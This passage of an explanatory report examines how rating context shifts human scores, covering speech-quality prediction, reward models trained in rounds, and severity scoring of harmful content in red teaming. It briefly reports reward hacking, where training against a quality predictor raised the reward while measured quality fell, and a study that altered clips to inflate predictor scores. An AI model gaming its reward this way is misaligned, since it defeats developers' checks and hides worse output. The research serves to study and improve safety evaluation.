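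### What the best entries did

The T05 entry combined a pretrained speech model with an image classifier applied to spectrograms (pictures of sound). Its training data mattered at least as much as this design. The team fine-tuned the model on results from its own listening test, in which 304 listeners gave 28,880 ratings to 95 of the better systems.

Besides revealing the offset, the new ratings helped the model rank systems. When Baba and colleagues left them out of the later multi-dataset model, the rank correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.72. An offset can't explain that drop, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. The model apparently learned finer differences between good systems from the ratings in a narrow test. Leaving out SOMOS, a large set of ratings of neural speech systems, lowered the correlation by about as much.

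The result is weaker evidence about how the model would do on entirely new systems. Both the original dataset and the team's own have 38 clips per system, which suggests that listeners rated the same recordings again, including the challenge's test clips. The shared recordings also served as anchor items, which let the model learn the offset between the tests. A developer whose two batches of ratings cover different chatbot answers couldn't expect a batch label to work as well.

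Team T06 used a retrieval method that looked up the training clips most similar to a new one and combined their ratings with a neural network's prediction. Huang and colleagues write that the team reported using only the provided training data, which contained no ratings from the narrower tests. They don't explain how the team's scores matched the new scale so closely. One possible explanation is the practice leaderboard, which showed teams how well they predicted ratings from the top-50% test.

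The 2025 challenge posed a similar problem. Teams got ratings from separate tests of speech at three sampling rates and had to predict ratings from a test that mixed all three. Every team beat the baseline, but Huang writes that the small number of systems led many participants to question the design.

### Speech models trained on predicted ratings

Developers already use predicted mean opinion scores as rewards. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a speech model whose only reward is its UTMOS score. UTMOS was trained on data from the 2022 challenge, which covered a very wide range of systems. Its rank correlation with the new ratings was 0.615 for the top 46 systems and 0.367 for the top 23. A developer who starts with good speech and rewards it with UTMOS is relying on the predictor in the range where its rankings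 are least accurate.

Reported results are mixed. In the *TTS-1 Technical Report*, training on the combined reward improved word accuracy, voice similarity and predicted quality. But the rewards measured those same three things, so the gains can't show whether listeners would agree that the speech improved. *FlowTTS-GRPO* reports that training on a single reward often raised that reward while worsening other essential measures, which is known as *reward hacking*.

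Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, trained a small model that removes noise from speech. They used a quality predictor trained on the 187-system ratings as the reward, with no penalty for drift. The reward rose by 0.26 points, but PESQ, a standard measure that compares processed speech with a clean original, fell by 0.23, and the signal-to-distortion ratio fell by 6.1 decibels.

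Scores from two other quality predictors, NISQA and UTMOS, also rose, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem. The fall in PESQ varied widely across the three training runs, and without a listening test nobody knows how much worse the speech sounded to people.

Alavi and Williamson also trained a program to raise predicted scores by slightly altering clips. They counted an attempt as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure got worse. The program succeeded on 90% of clips against NISQA and 6% against UTMOS. The choice of predictor therefore strongly affects how easily scores can be inflated, even though UTMOS ranks the best systems poorly.

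None of these studies isolates context effects. Even a predictor trained on perfectly consistent ratings could give high scores to distortions absent from its training data, so researchers who link the batches still need to check the trained model with new human ratings.

### Raters whose standards rise with the model

Developers often collect ratings in rounds. They train the chatbot, have people rate its new answers, update the reward model and start again. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found early evidence that people's feedback depends on how the learner currently behaves. People may praise an action by a beginner but not the same action by a more skilled learner. The researchers proposed treating feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the learner's usual behavior. Such feedback is useful when people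 give it but hard to reuse after the usual behavior has changed.

Suppose the answers have an average quality of 4 in the first round and 6 in the second. Without context effects, their average ratings would be 2.6 and 3.4. If text raters raised their standards by 60% of the improvement, the largest shift in Schinkel-Bielefeld's listening test, the second average would be 2.92, and only 0.32 of the 0.8-point improvement would appear in the reward model's training labels. An answer with a quality of 6 would get a label of 3.4 in the first round and 2.92 in the second, so the model could learn to prefer the older chatbot's style.

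Training only on the latest round avoids the conflict between labels, but if the latest answers are all fairly good, the reward model is no longer trained on bad ones and may fail to penalize them when the chatbot's behavior changes. It's safer to keep the old data and add some old answers to each new round as anchors.

A developer who has collected several rounds of ratings can train a separate reward model on each round and use every model to score the same saved answers. If the newer models give lower scores but rank the answers in the same order, the raters' standards have probably risen. The saved answers should resemble those in every round, because a reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers can be wrong for other reasons.

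### Learning from order within a batch

A developer can also train a reward model only on which item in each pair got the higher rating. Within batch A and within batch B, every pair of ratings is in the right order. All the reversals come from comparing ratings across the two batches, so the developer can avoid them by forming pairs only within a batch.

Speech researchers have trained models on preferences between clips that the same listener rated in the same test. A listener who gave one clip a 4 and another a 3 counts as preferring the first. This removes the listener's leniency and any offset, gain or curve that the test's context caused. In *Preference-based training framework for automatic speech quality assessment using deep neural network* (2023), a model trained this way ranked speech systems significantly better than UTMOS.

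The same line of work led to a method called E2EPref. In the 2025 survey *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper reports that E2EPref also improved on a UTMOS baseline and was more robust to range-equalizing bias. This allowed its developers to combine several datasets effectively, although Cooper writes elsewhere that researchers can't simply merge scores from separate listening tests.

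Several newer projects take the same approach. *Unifying Listener Scoring Scales* (Hu, Yasuda and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to learn one scale for all listeners, because averaging ordinal ratings can distort them. *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turns six sets of speech ratings into preferences. The best type of reward model predicted about 80% of these preferences correctly, and most errors involved clips with very similar scores.

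Training only on pairs from the same batch avoids false comparisons between batches, but it provides no direct evidence of how answers in different batches compare. If all the bullet-point answers are in batch A and all the paragraphs are in batch B, adding ten points to the reward of every bullet-point answer leaves the reward difference in every pair unchanged. The labels therefore can't determine whether bullet points are better, and which format the model scores higher will depend on arbitrary details of training.

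A few comparisons between batches fill this gap. In *Continual Subjective Evaluation Method of Speech by Merging Sort-based Preference Tests*, Yasuda, Yamagishi and Toda (2025) split 60 good speech systems into two sets of 30. Listeners compared systems within each set until an algorithm could rank them, then compared systems from different sets to merge the two rankings. The algorithm chose each next pair, so the final ranking used only 216 of the 1,770 possible pairs. Fewer than half of those 216 pairs differed significantly, so the order of systems ranked close together remains uncertain.

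### Rating categories as ranks

In robotics, Kharyal and colleagues use only the order of the rating categories. At each training step, their method draws one stretch of behavior from each category, adds up the predicted rewards for each stretch and ranks the totals. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted ranks and the human ones. If the correct ranks are 1, 2 and 0 and the model predicts 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3\approx 0.67$. The method uses a smoothed version of ranking so that small changes in the reward can reduce the loss.

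Unlike ordinary regression, this method doesn't assume that "bad", "neutral" and "good" are evenly spaced, but its theory does assume that everything in a higher category is better than everything in a lower one. A shift between batches breaks that assumption, since an early attempt labeled "good" may be worse than a later one labeled "neutral". Drawing each set of examples from a single batch would solve this.

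Kharyal and colleagues tested the method with eight people, who chose their own number of categories, from 4 to 12. Robots trained on these ratings learned faster and performed better than robots trained with an earlier rating-based method. But participants rated a fixed set of recordings, and in the experiments where the robot improved between rounds, a formula supplied the ratings. Human standards could not rise in either case, so the method has not been tested on such a change.

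Other methods keep some of the numerical information. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a video reward model to match the difference between two human scores instead of the scores themselves. They argue that a reward model mainly needs to order outputs correctly, with meaningful gaps between their scores, and that a model trained to fit absolute scores easily overfits when data are scarce. They were mostly concerned with a different kind of drift, in which an AI model's own scores bunch together or change with the wording of the prompt. Giving one model explicit criteria raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.26 to 0.47.

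*TrustRoboReward* corrects scores that contradict direct comparisons. Suppose comparisons rank four attempts at a task from worst to best, but their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The method replaces each of the two middle scores with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5. In its training data, where an AI model supplied the labels, this reduced the share of contradictory pairs from 20% to zero. The corrections apply only among attempts at the same task, so they can't remove a shift between tasks or batches.

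The choice of training target determines which distortions reach the reward model:

| What the model learns from | Offset in a batch | Gain in a batch | Curve in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled scores | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Score differences within a batch | Cancels | Learned | Learned |
| Order within a batch | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Order across unlinked batches | Can reverse pairs | Can reverse pairs | Can reverse pairs |

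When a reward model learns from the ranking of answers, its rewards no longer correspond to points on the rating scale, which is a problem for developers who need thresholds. They can restore the scale by fitting a rising curve from the rewards of anchor items to their linked scores. The curve won't change how the model ranks answers, and developers can refit it without retraining the model if a later batch improves the link.

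## Scoring the severity of harmful content

A severity score rates how harmful an item is, and safety teams usually attach an action to it. A response that scores 4 or more might go to a specialist, delay a release or enter the training data as an example of what the model must never write. A half-point shift can therefore determine whether anyone examines a dangerous response, even if the same shift would barely change a reward model's ranking of ordinary ones.

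The choice of threshold matters even without a context effect. In *red teaming*, people or programs attack a model to find out whether it will produce harmful output, and researchers usually report the share of attacks that succeed. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, had an AI model score 1,040 responses to such attacks from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as a success, and 1.3% when only a 5 did. With another prompt and a scale from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff they tried, because the scores clustered at 0 and 10. The threshold affects the success rate most when many scores fall in the middle of the scale, which is also where a change of ranks can shift scores most.

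Severe items are also rare. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, trained a classifier that found 64% of the most severe items in its test data and wrongly labeled 2.65% of the other items as most severe. Suppose one response in 1,000 is that severe. Out of a million responses, the classifier would catch 640 severe ones and wrongly flag about 26,500 others. Only about one in 42 flagged responses would be severe, so milder items would make up nearly all of the context for people reviewing them.

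On a bounded scale, items that differ greatly in severity can also get the same top score. Instructions for a pipe bomb and a nerve agent may both get a 5, although the nerve agent could kill far more people. People may also be less sensitive to differences in magnitude when judging harm. In four experiments with 1,617 participants, Tan, Anderson and Basu (2025), in *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, asked how responsible two people were for similar acts of different magnitude. The difference in magnitude affected the answers less when the acts were immoral than when they were moral.

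### What the levels mean in existing scales

Some scales define their levels only with adjectives. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's models say harmful things. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. Agreement on the success of attacks was low, with a kappa of 0.32.

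This scale measures the attacker's success, which depends on what the attacker expected. Someone whose last four attempts all failed might give a 4 for a mildly rude reply, while someone who had just obtained bomb instructions might give the same reply a 1. The team also tried asking how harmful and how actionable the responses were, but saw no clear signal in the answers. Instead, it had the attacker pick the more harmful of two responses at each turn, and trained its harmlessness model on those choices.

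PKU-SafeRLHF comes much closer to defining levels by consequences. It contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs in 19 categories of harm, and the unsafe ones have one of three severity levels:

| Level | Impact | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a small social effect, with no law broken | The people affected |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death, and possibly a crime | Government or professionals |
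| Severe | Mass casualties or large economic or environmental losses | National or international bodies |

The last column of the scale is the least sensitive to context, because the other items in a batch don't change who would have to deal with a poisoned reservoir. Context can more easily affect how raters apply "slight" and "noticeable." The guidelines also give examples for each category, and not every category uses the whole scale. For example, copyright violations have no severe level, and human trafficking has no minor one. This should discourage raters from giving the worst copyright violation in a batch the top score.

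One worked example in the guidelines conflicts with the definitions. In it, a response advises a student to lure a classmate into an alley and beat him with an iron rod. The guidelines classify this as minor harm because the injuries are unlikely to threaten the classmate's life. But such a beating is a crime, and the definition of minor harm excludes crimes. A rater who follows the definition will therefore choose a different level from one who follows the example.

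Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest labels, which human annotators then refined. In the project's quality checks, agreement between the groups of people and GPT-4 ranged from 82% to 88%. Because annotators saw the suggestions first, these figures don't show how consistently people would apply the levels on their own, or whether they would apply them the same way to a different batch.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, combines the severity of harm with its likelihood. An AI model rates each unsafe response as negligible, low, moderate or high. A response whose worst case is moderate harm is rated low if that harm is unlikely and moderate if its likelihood is "non-trivial". The scale refers to consequences but still describes their size in adjectives. The definitions of "negligible" and "high" also overlap, because a response whose worst case is catastrophic but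 extremely unlikely meets both.

Many research papers give raters even less guidance. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that did the scoring. Some scoring prompts had detailed rules, while others only asked for a rating of harm from 1 to 5.

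### A cruel prank and a war crime

If a scale has no fixed points, comparing ratings from separate groups can give absurd results. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (Chituc, Crockett and Scholl, 2026) demonstrated this in nine experiments. On ordinary rating scales, people seemed to judge a humiliating prank to be as immoral as an internationally recognized war crime involving murder, or worse.

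In an online summary of the work, Chituc (2025) explains that people rated the war crime as worse than the prank only when they saw both. People who see just one act apparently judge it against others of its kind, so they rate the prank as terrible for a prank and the murder as bad for a war crime. The number 9 got a higher rating for size than 221 for much the same reason.

The absurd result disappeared when people used magnitude estimation with a stated benchmark. They rated the war crime far above the prank whether they judged the acts together or separately. Magnitude estimation also has no upper limit, which may have contributed to the change, so a developer who wants to keep a five-point scale would need to test whether a benchmark alone is enough.

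The choice of scale can also reverse a research finding. Chituc and colleagues reexamined a study of *moral luck*, the question of whether people deserve more blame when chance makes their actions turn out badly. Magnitude estimation led to essentially the opposite conclusion from ordinary ratings.

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues described a similar problem in the courts. They argued that people who judge a single case spontaneously compare it with others in the same category of harm. Each judgment seems sensible by itself, but the same people would reject the overall pattern if they could see it.

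Severity scores can be hard to compare across topics when safety teams assign raters by topic. If one group of raters sees only harassment and another sees only weapons, both may give their worst items a 5 and their middling ones a 3. The two queues would then have similar average scores even if the weapons content were more harmful, and a team that used those averages to divide its budget would spend too little on weapons.

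Raters' backgrounds may similarly affect how they use a severity scale. A study summarized on Chituc's Stanford University profile page replicated a finding that women report more intense anger than men, but the difference disappeared on a scale designed for groups that may disagree about what "very intense" means. Someone who has reviewed violent material for a year may likewise have a different idea of "very severe" from someone who started last week.

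### Milder items after severe ones

Simple contrast predicts that a bad act will seem less bad after a worse one. In 1976, Albert Pepitone and Mark DiNubile reported that an assault seemed less serious after a homicide than after another assault. The hate speech ratings that Beck describes shifted in the same direction.

*Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025) reports seven experiments with 6,075 US adults. Participants readily judged a worse act more harshly when they saw it after a milder one, but they were much less willing to judge the milder act more leniently when they saw the worse one first.

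The first experiment used two real cases. More than 80 women had accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of violent sexual assault, and five women had accused the comedian Louis CK of milder misconduct. Participants read about the cases one at a time and chose a punishment from 0 (none) to 10 (the death penalty). In another experiment, participants set prison sentences for pairs of crimes that differed only in a quantity, such as the number of victims.

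| Case | Judged first | Judged after the other case | Prediction of simple contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis CK (0 to 10) | 4.92 | 5.49 | Lower |
| Harvey Weinstein (0 to 10) | 7.57 | 7.85 | Higher |
| Sexual assault of two children | 30.4 years | 38.4 years | Lower |
| Sexual assault of three children | 40.9 years | 38.2 years | Higher |
| Armed robbery of one store | 9.8 years | 10.6 years | Lower |
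| Armed robbery of several stores | 11.9 years | 14.4 years | Higher |

People judged all three milder cases more harshly after seeing the worse case, although the difference for the single robbery wasn't statistically significant. They also judged two of the three worse cases significantly more harshly when those came second, as contrast predicts. In the prison experiment, people who saw the worse crime first gave both crimes the same sentence 63% of the time, compared with 23% for those who saw the milder one first.

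Geiser and colleagues think people worry that calling one crime less bad will sound like excusing it. Their evidence fits this explanation well. Participants gave a morality rating of 4.42 out of 7 to a person who said that the milder of two sexual misconduct cases deserved "much less" punishment, and 5.16 to a person who refused to make the distinction. People were also most reluctant to make such distinctions for crimes they thought it most important to condemn, such as school shootings, and showed almost no reluctance for denting a car.

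Another explanation is that outrage at the first case spills over onto the second. To test this, the researchers showed people pairs of crimes side by side. People asked which crime deserved *more* punishment called them equal 35% of the time, while those asked which deserved *less* did so 60% of the time. Spillover can't easily explain that gap, because both groups saw the same two crimes together. However, the researchers could not fully rule out that the gap arose because calling a terrible crime "less bad" sounds odd.

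The experiments don't show how large the effect would be for someone who scores hundreds of chatbot responses, because participants judged only a few cases and were punishing people instead of rating texts. The shift of 0.57 points for Louis CK is equivalent to 0.23 points on a scale from 1 to 5, much less than the 1.33-point gap between batches A and B. A shift of that size would still be enough to raise an item from 3.40 to 3.63, which rounds to 4 instead of 3.

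When a queue puts the worst items first, raters will score later items too low and miss some dangerous ones if simple contrast dominates, or score them too high and overload the specialists if reluctance to downplay dominates. The balance could differ by topic, since raters may be more reluctant to downplay child abuse than spam. This is another reason to shuffle the queue instead of correcting the scores afterward.

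### When severe items become rare

A related effect appears when the thing people are looking for becomes rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes a 2018 study in which David Levari and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple. After blue dots became infrequent, people began to call some purple dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. The researchers named this effect *prevalence-induced concept change*. It persisted when they warned people about it and when they paid people to resist it.

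The range-frequency model predicts this widening. When most of the severe items disappear from a batch, an item of middling severity rises in rank and gets a higher score. Raters on a safety project would start calling items "severe" that they used to call moderate, and the number of items rated severe would fall more slowly than the real danger.

Later work shows that the effect is less reliable than the original experiments suggest. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. Without feedback, they widened their idea of the target only slightly when it was rare, and the change wasn't statistically significant. With feedback after each answer, the effect reversed, and people became more reluctant to report the rare target. That caution carried over into the next block of images. The researchers found no sign that expertise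 mattered, although they measured it only crudely.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) likewise notes that rare targets can bias judgments in two opposite directions, depending on feedback. This matters to anyone who inserts test items with known answers and tells raters when they get one wrong. When few items in the queue are severe, such feedback might shift raters from flagging too many items to missing severe ones. The evidence comes from images with a correct answer, so the risk for severity ratings is plausible but unmeasured.

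### A fixed threshold with changing finds

Suppose the qualities in batches A, B and C are severities from 0 (harmless) to 10, and a red team sends an item to a specialist if its average severity score rounds to 4 or 5. In batch A, where most items are mild, the item with a severity of 6 averages 3.87, which rounds to 4, so the team sends it. In batch B, where most items are severe, the same item averages 2.53, which rounds to 3, so the team doesn't.

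On a scale fixed at 0 and 10, this item would score 3.4, so batch A produces a false alarm. Batch B produces a more dangerous mistake, because a different item with a severity of 7 should score 3.8 but gets 3.07, and no specialist sees it.

| Batch | Items that should go to a specialist | Items that do |
|---|---|---|
| A: mostly mild | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| B: mostly severe | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| C: like B, but without the harmless item | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

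Suppose safety training works, and over a year the red team's findings change from those in batch B to those in batch A. The share that should go to a specialist falls by four-fifths, from 71% to 14%, but the share recorded as needing one only halves, from 57% to 29%. The team underestimates its progress, and by then half of the items that reach specialists don't need their attention. If those items also become training examples of forbidden content, the model may learn to refuse requests that earlier raters considered acceptable.

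A program whose finds grow worse has the opposite problem. Suppose a more capable model changes the finds from those in batch A to those in batch B. The share of dangerous items rises fivefold, but the recorded share only doubles. If the finds then change to those in batch C, a moderately harmful item replaces the harmless one, and the recorded share falls from 57% to 43% because raters now score the items with severities of 7 and 8 below the threshold. A manager who saw only the recorded shares might become less concerned, even though batch C is the most harmful of the three.

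One extreme find can hide several others. If the team adds an item with a severity of 20 to batch B and raters stretch the scale to fit it, the scores of three dangerous items fall below the threshold:

| Severity | Score in batch B | Score after the extreme find |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.60 | 2.66 |
| 9 | 4.13 | 3.04 |
| 9.5 | 4.57 | 3.38 |

Raters might instead keep the old scale and leave the three items' scores unchanged. They would then give the new item a 5, the same score as the previous worst item (severity 10), even though the new item is twice as severe.

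These figures assume that raters weight range and rank equally and don't remember earlier finds, so real shifts are probably smaller. If raters are reluctant to downplay harm, that would also counteract the contrast effect, and it might raise the scores of milder items after an extreme find.

### Keeping the threshold in place

A team can start by defining severity levels by their consequences. The answer to "Could a person with no training carry this out?" depends less on context than the answer to "How harmful is this?" An experiment by Geiser and colleagues offers indirect support. They asked people about two drunk drivers, one who killed one pedestrian and one who killed three. When people said how much punishment the drivers *should* get, the wording of the question changed the share of "equal" answers from 27% to 46%. When they predicted what a court *would* do, the share changed only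 from 13% to 17%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Asking raters to predict harm instead of condemning it may therefore make them less reluctant to give low scores.

Raters need to know a subject to predict the consequences of content about it, however. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who could program could judge whether harmful code would run, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Definitions based on consequences therefore require specialist raters for some topics, which costs more. No experiment seems to have tested whether such definitions keep severity scores stable when the batch changes.

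Benchmark cases with stated scores could stay on the screen while raters work. The prank and war crime experiments are the best evidence for this remedy, although they used moral acts and open-ended numbers. Ratings of Zieliński's shared audio anchors did shift with the batch, but his listeners had to rate the anchors themselves, whereas these benchmarks would have fixed scores. If raters follow those scores, an item that is worse than the benchmark for 3 and milder than the one for 4 must score between 3 and 4 in any batch. Two benchmarks close to the threshold, one on each side, would protect the decision better than a set spread evenly over the scale.

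The benchmarks should come from several categories of harm, so that raters in the harassment queue don't treat the worst harassment as the top of the scale. Choosing them takes work, because the team has to agree on how a privacy breach compares with a bomb recipe. The choice affects every later score, so a poor benchmark introduces a consistent error.

Including the same anchor items in every batch can reveal a shift in ratings but not prevent it. For severity, most anchors should lie near the threshold for sending items to specialists, where a shift changes decisions. If raters score 200 anchors each month, the margin of error for a change in the share of anchors sent to specialists is about 10 percentage points, ignoring differences between raters. There seem to be no published tests of anchors on severity ratings.

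The same raters shouldn't see the same constant items every month. *Normalizing* (Lewis, 2025) summarizes work by Daniel Effron and William Brady, who found that hearing about a transgression repeatedly dampens people's emotional response, which can make them condemn it less. Raters could therefore score familiar items lower while judging new ones as strictly as before. A correction based on the familiar items would then raise every new score too far. Rotating a larger set of constant items avoids this but exposes raters to more harmful material.

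A direct comparison may be enough to decide whether an item should go to a specialist. The rater sees the item beside a benchmark that only just deserves a specialist's attention and says whether the item is more harmful, equally harmful or less harmful. Items judged more harmful or equally harmful should go to the specialist. The question's wording should stay the same in every batch because it affects how often people choose "equal". The benchmark should come from the same category as the item, since Mellers and Birnbaum's dot experiments favor comparisons within one kind, though nobody appears to have repeated them with harmful text. PKU-SafeRLHF has 19 categories and could need a separate benchmark for nearly every one.

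Extreme harms are better handled outside the ordinary scale. Raters can send an item straight to specialists, whatever its score, if it meets any of a short list of conditions, such as giving workable instructions for a weapon that could kill many people. Raters then don't need to reserve the 5 for catastrophes, and finding one extreme item is less likely to make them score other dangerous items below the threshold. The specialists can use magnitude estimation to record how much worse one extreme case is than another. Because no list can cover every new kind of harm, the form also needs a box for "worse than any benchmark". This arrangement hasn't been tested as a remedy for context effects, and a rater who finds an extreme item can still remember it while scoring others.

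A team can test any of these remedies by running the randomized two-batch experiment with and without the remedy and comparing the share of target items that cross the threshold. Detecting a difference between 50% and 35% within one version takes about 170 independent decisions per batch. Showing that the remedy reduces the difference takes more, but 170 per batch is usually enough to detect a version that still sends the same text to a specialist in one batch and not in the other.
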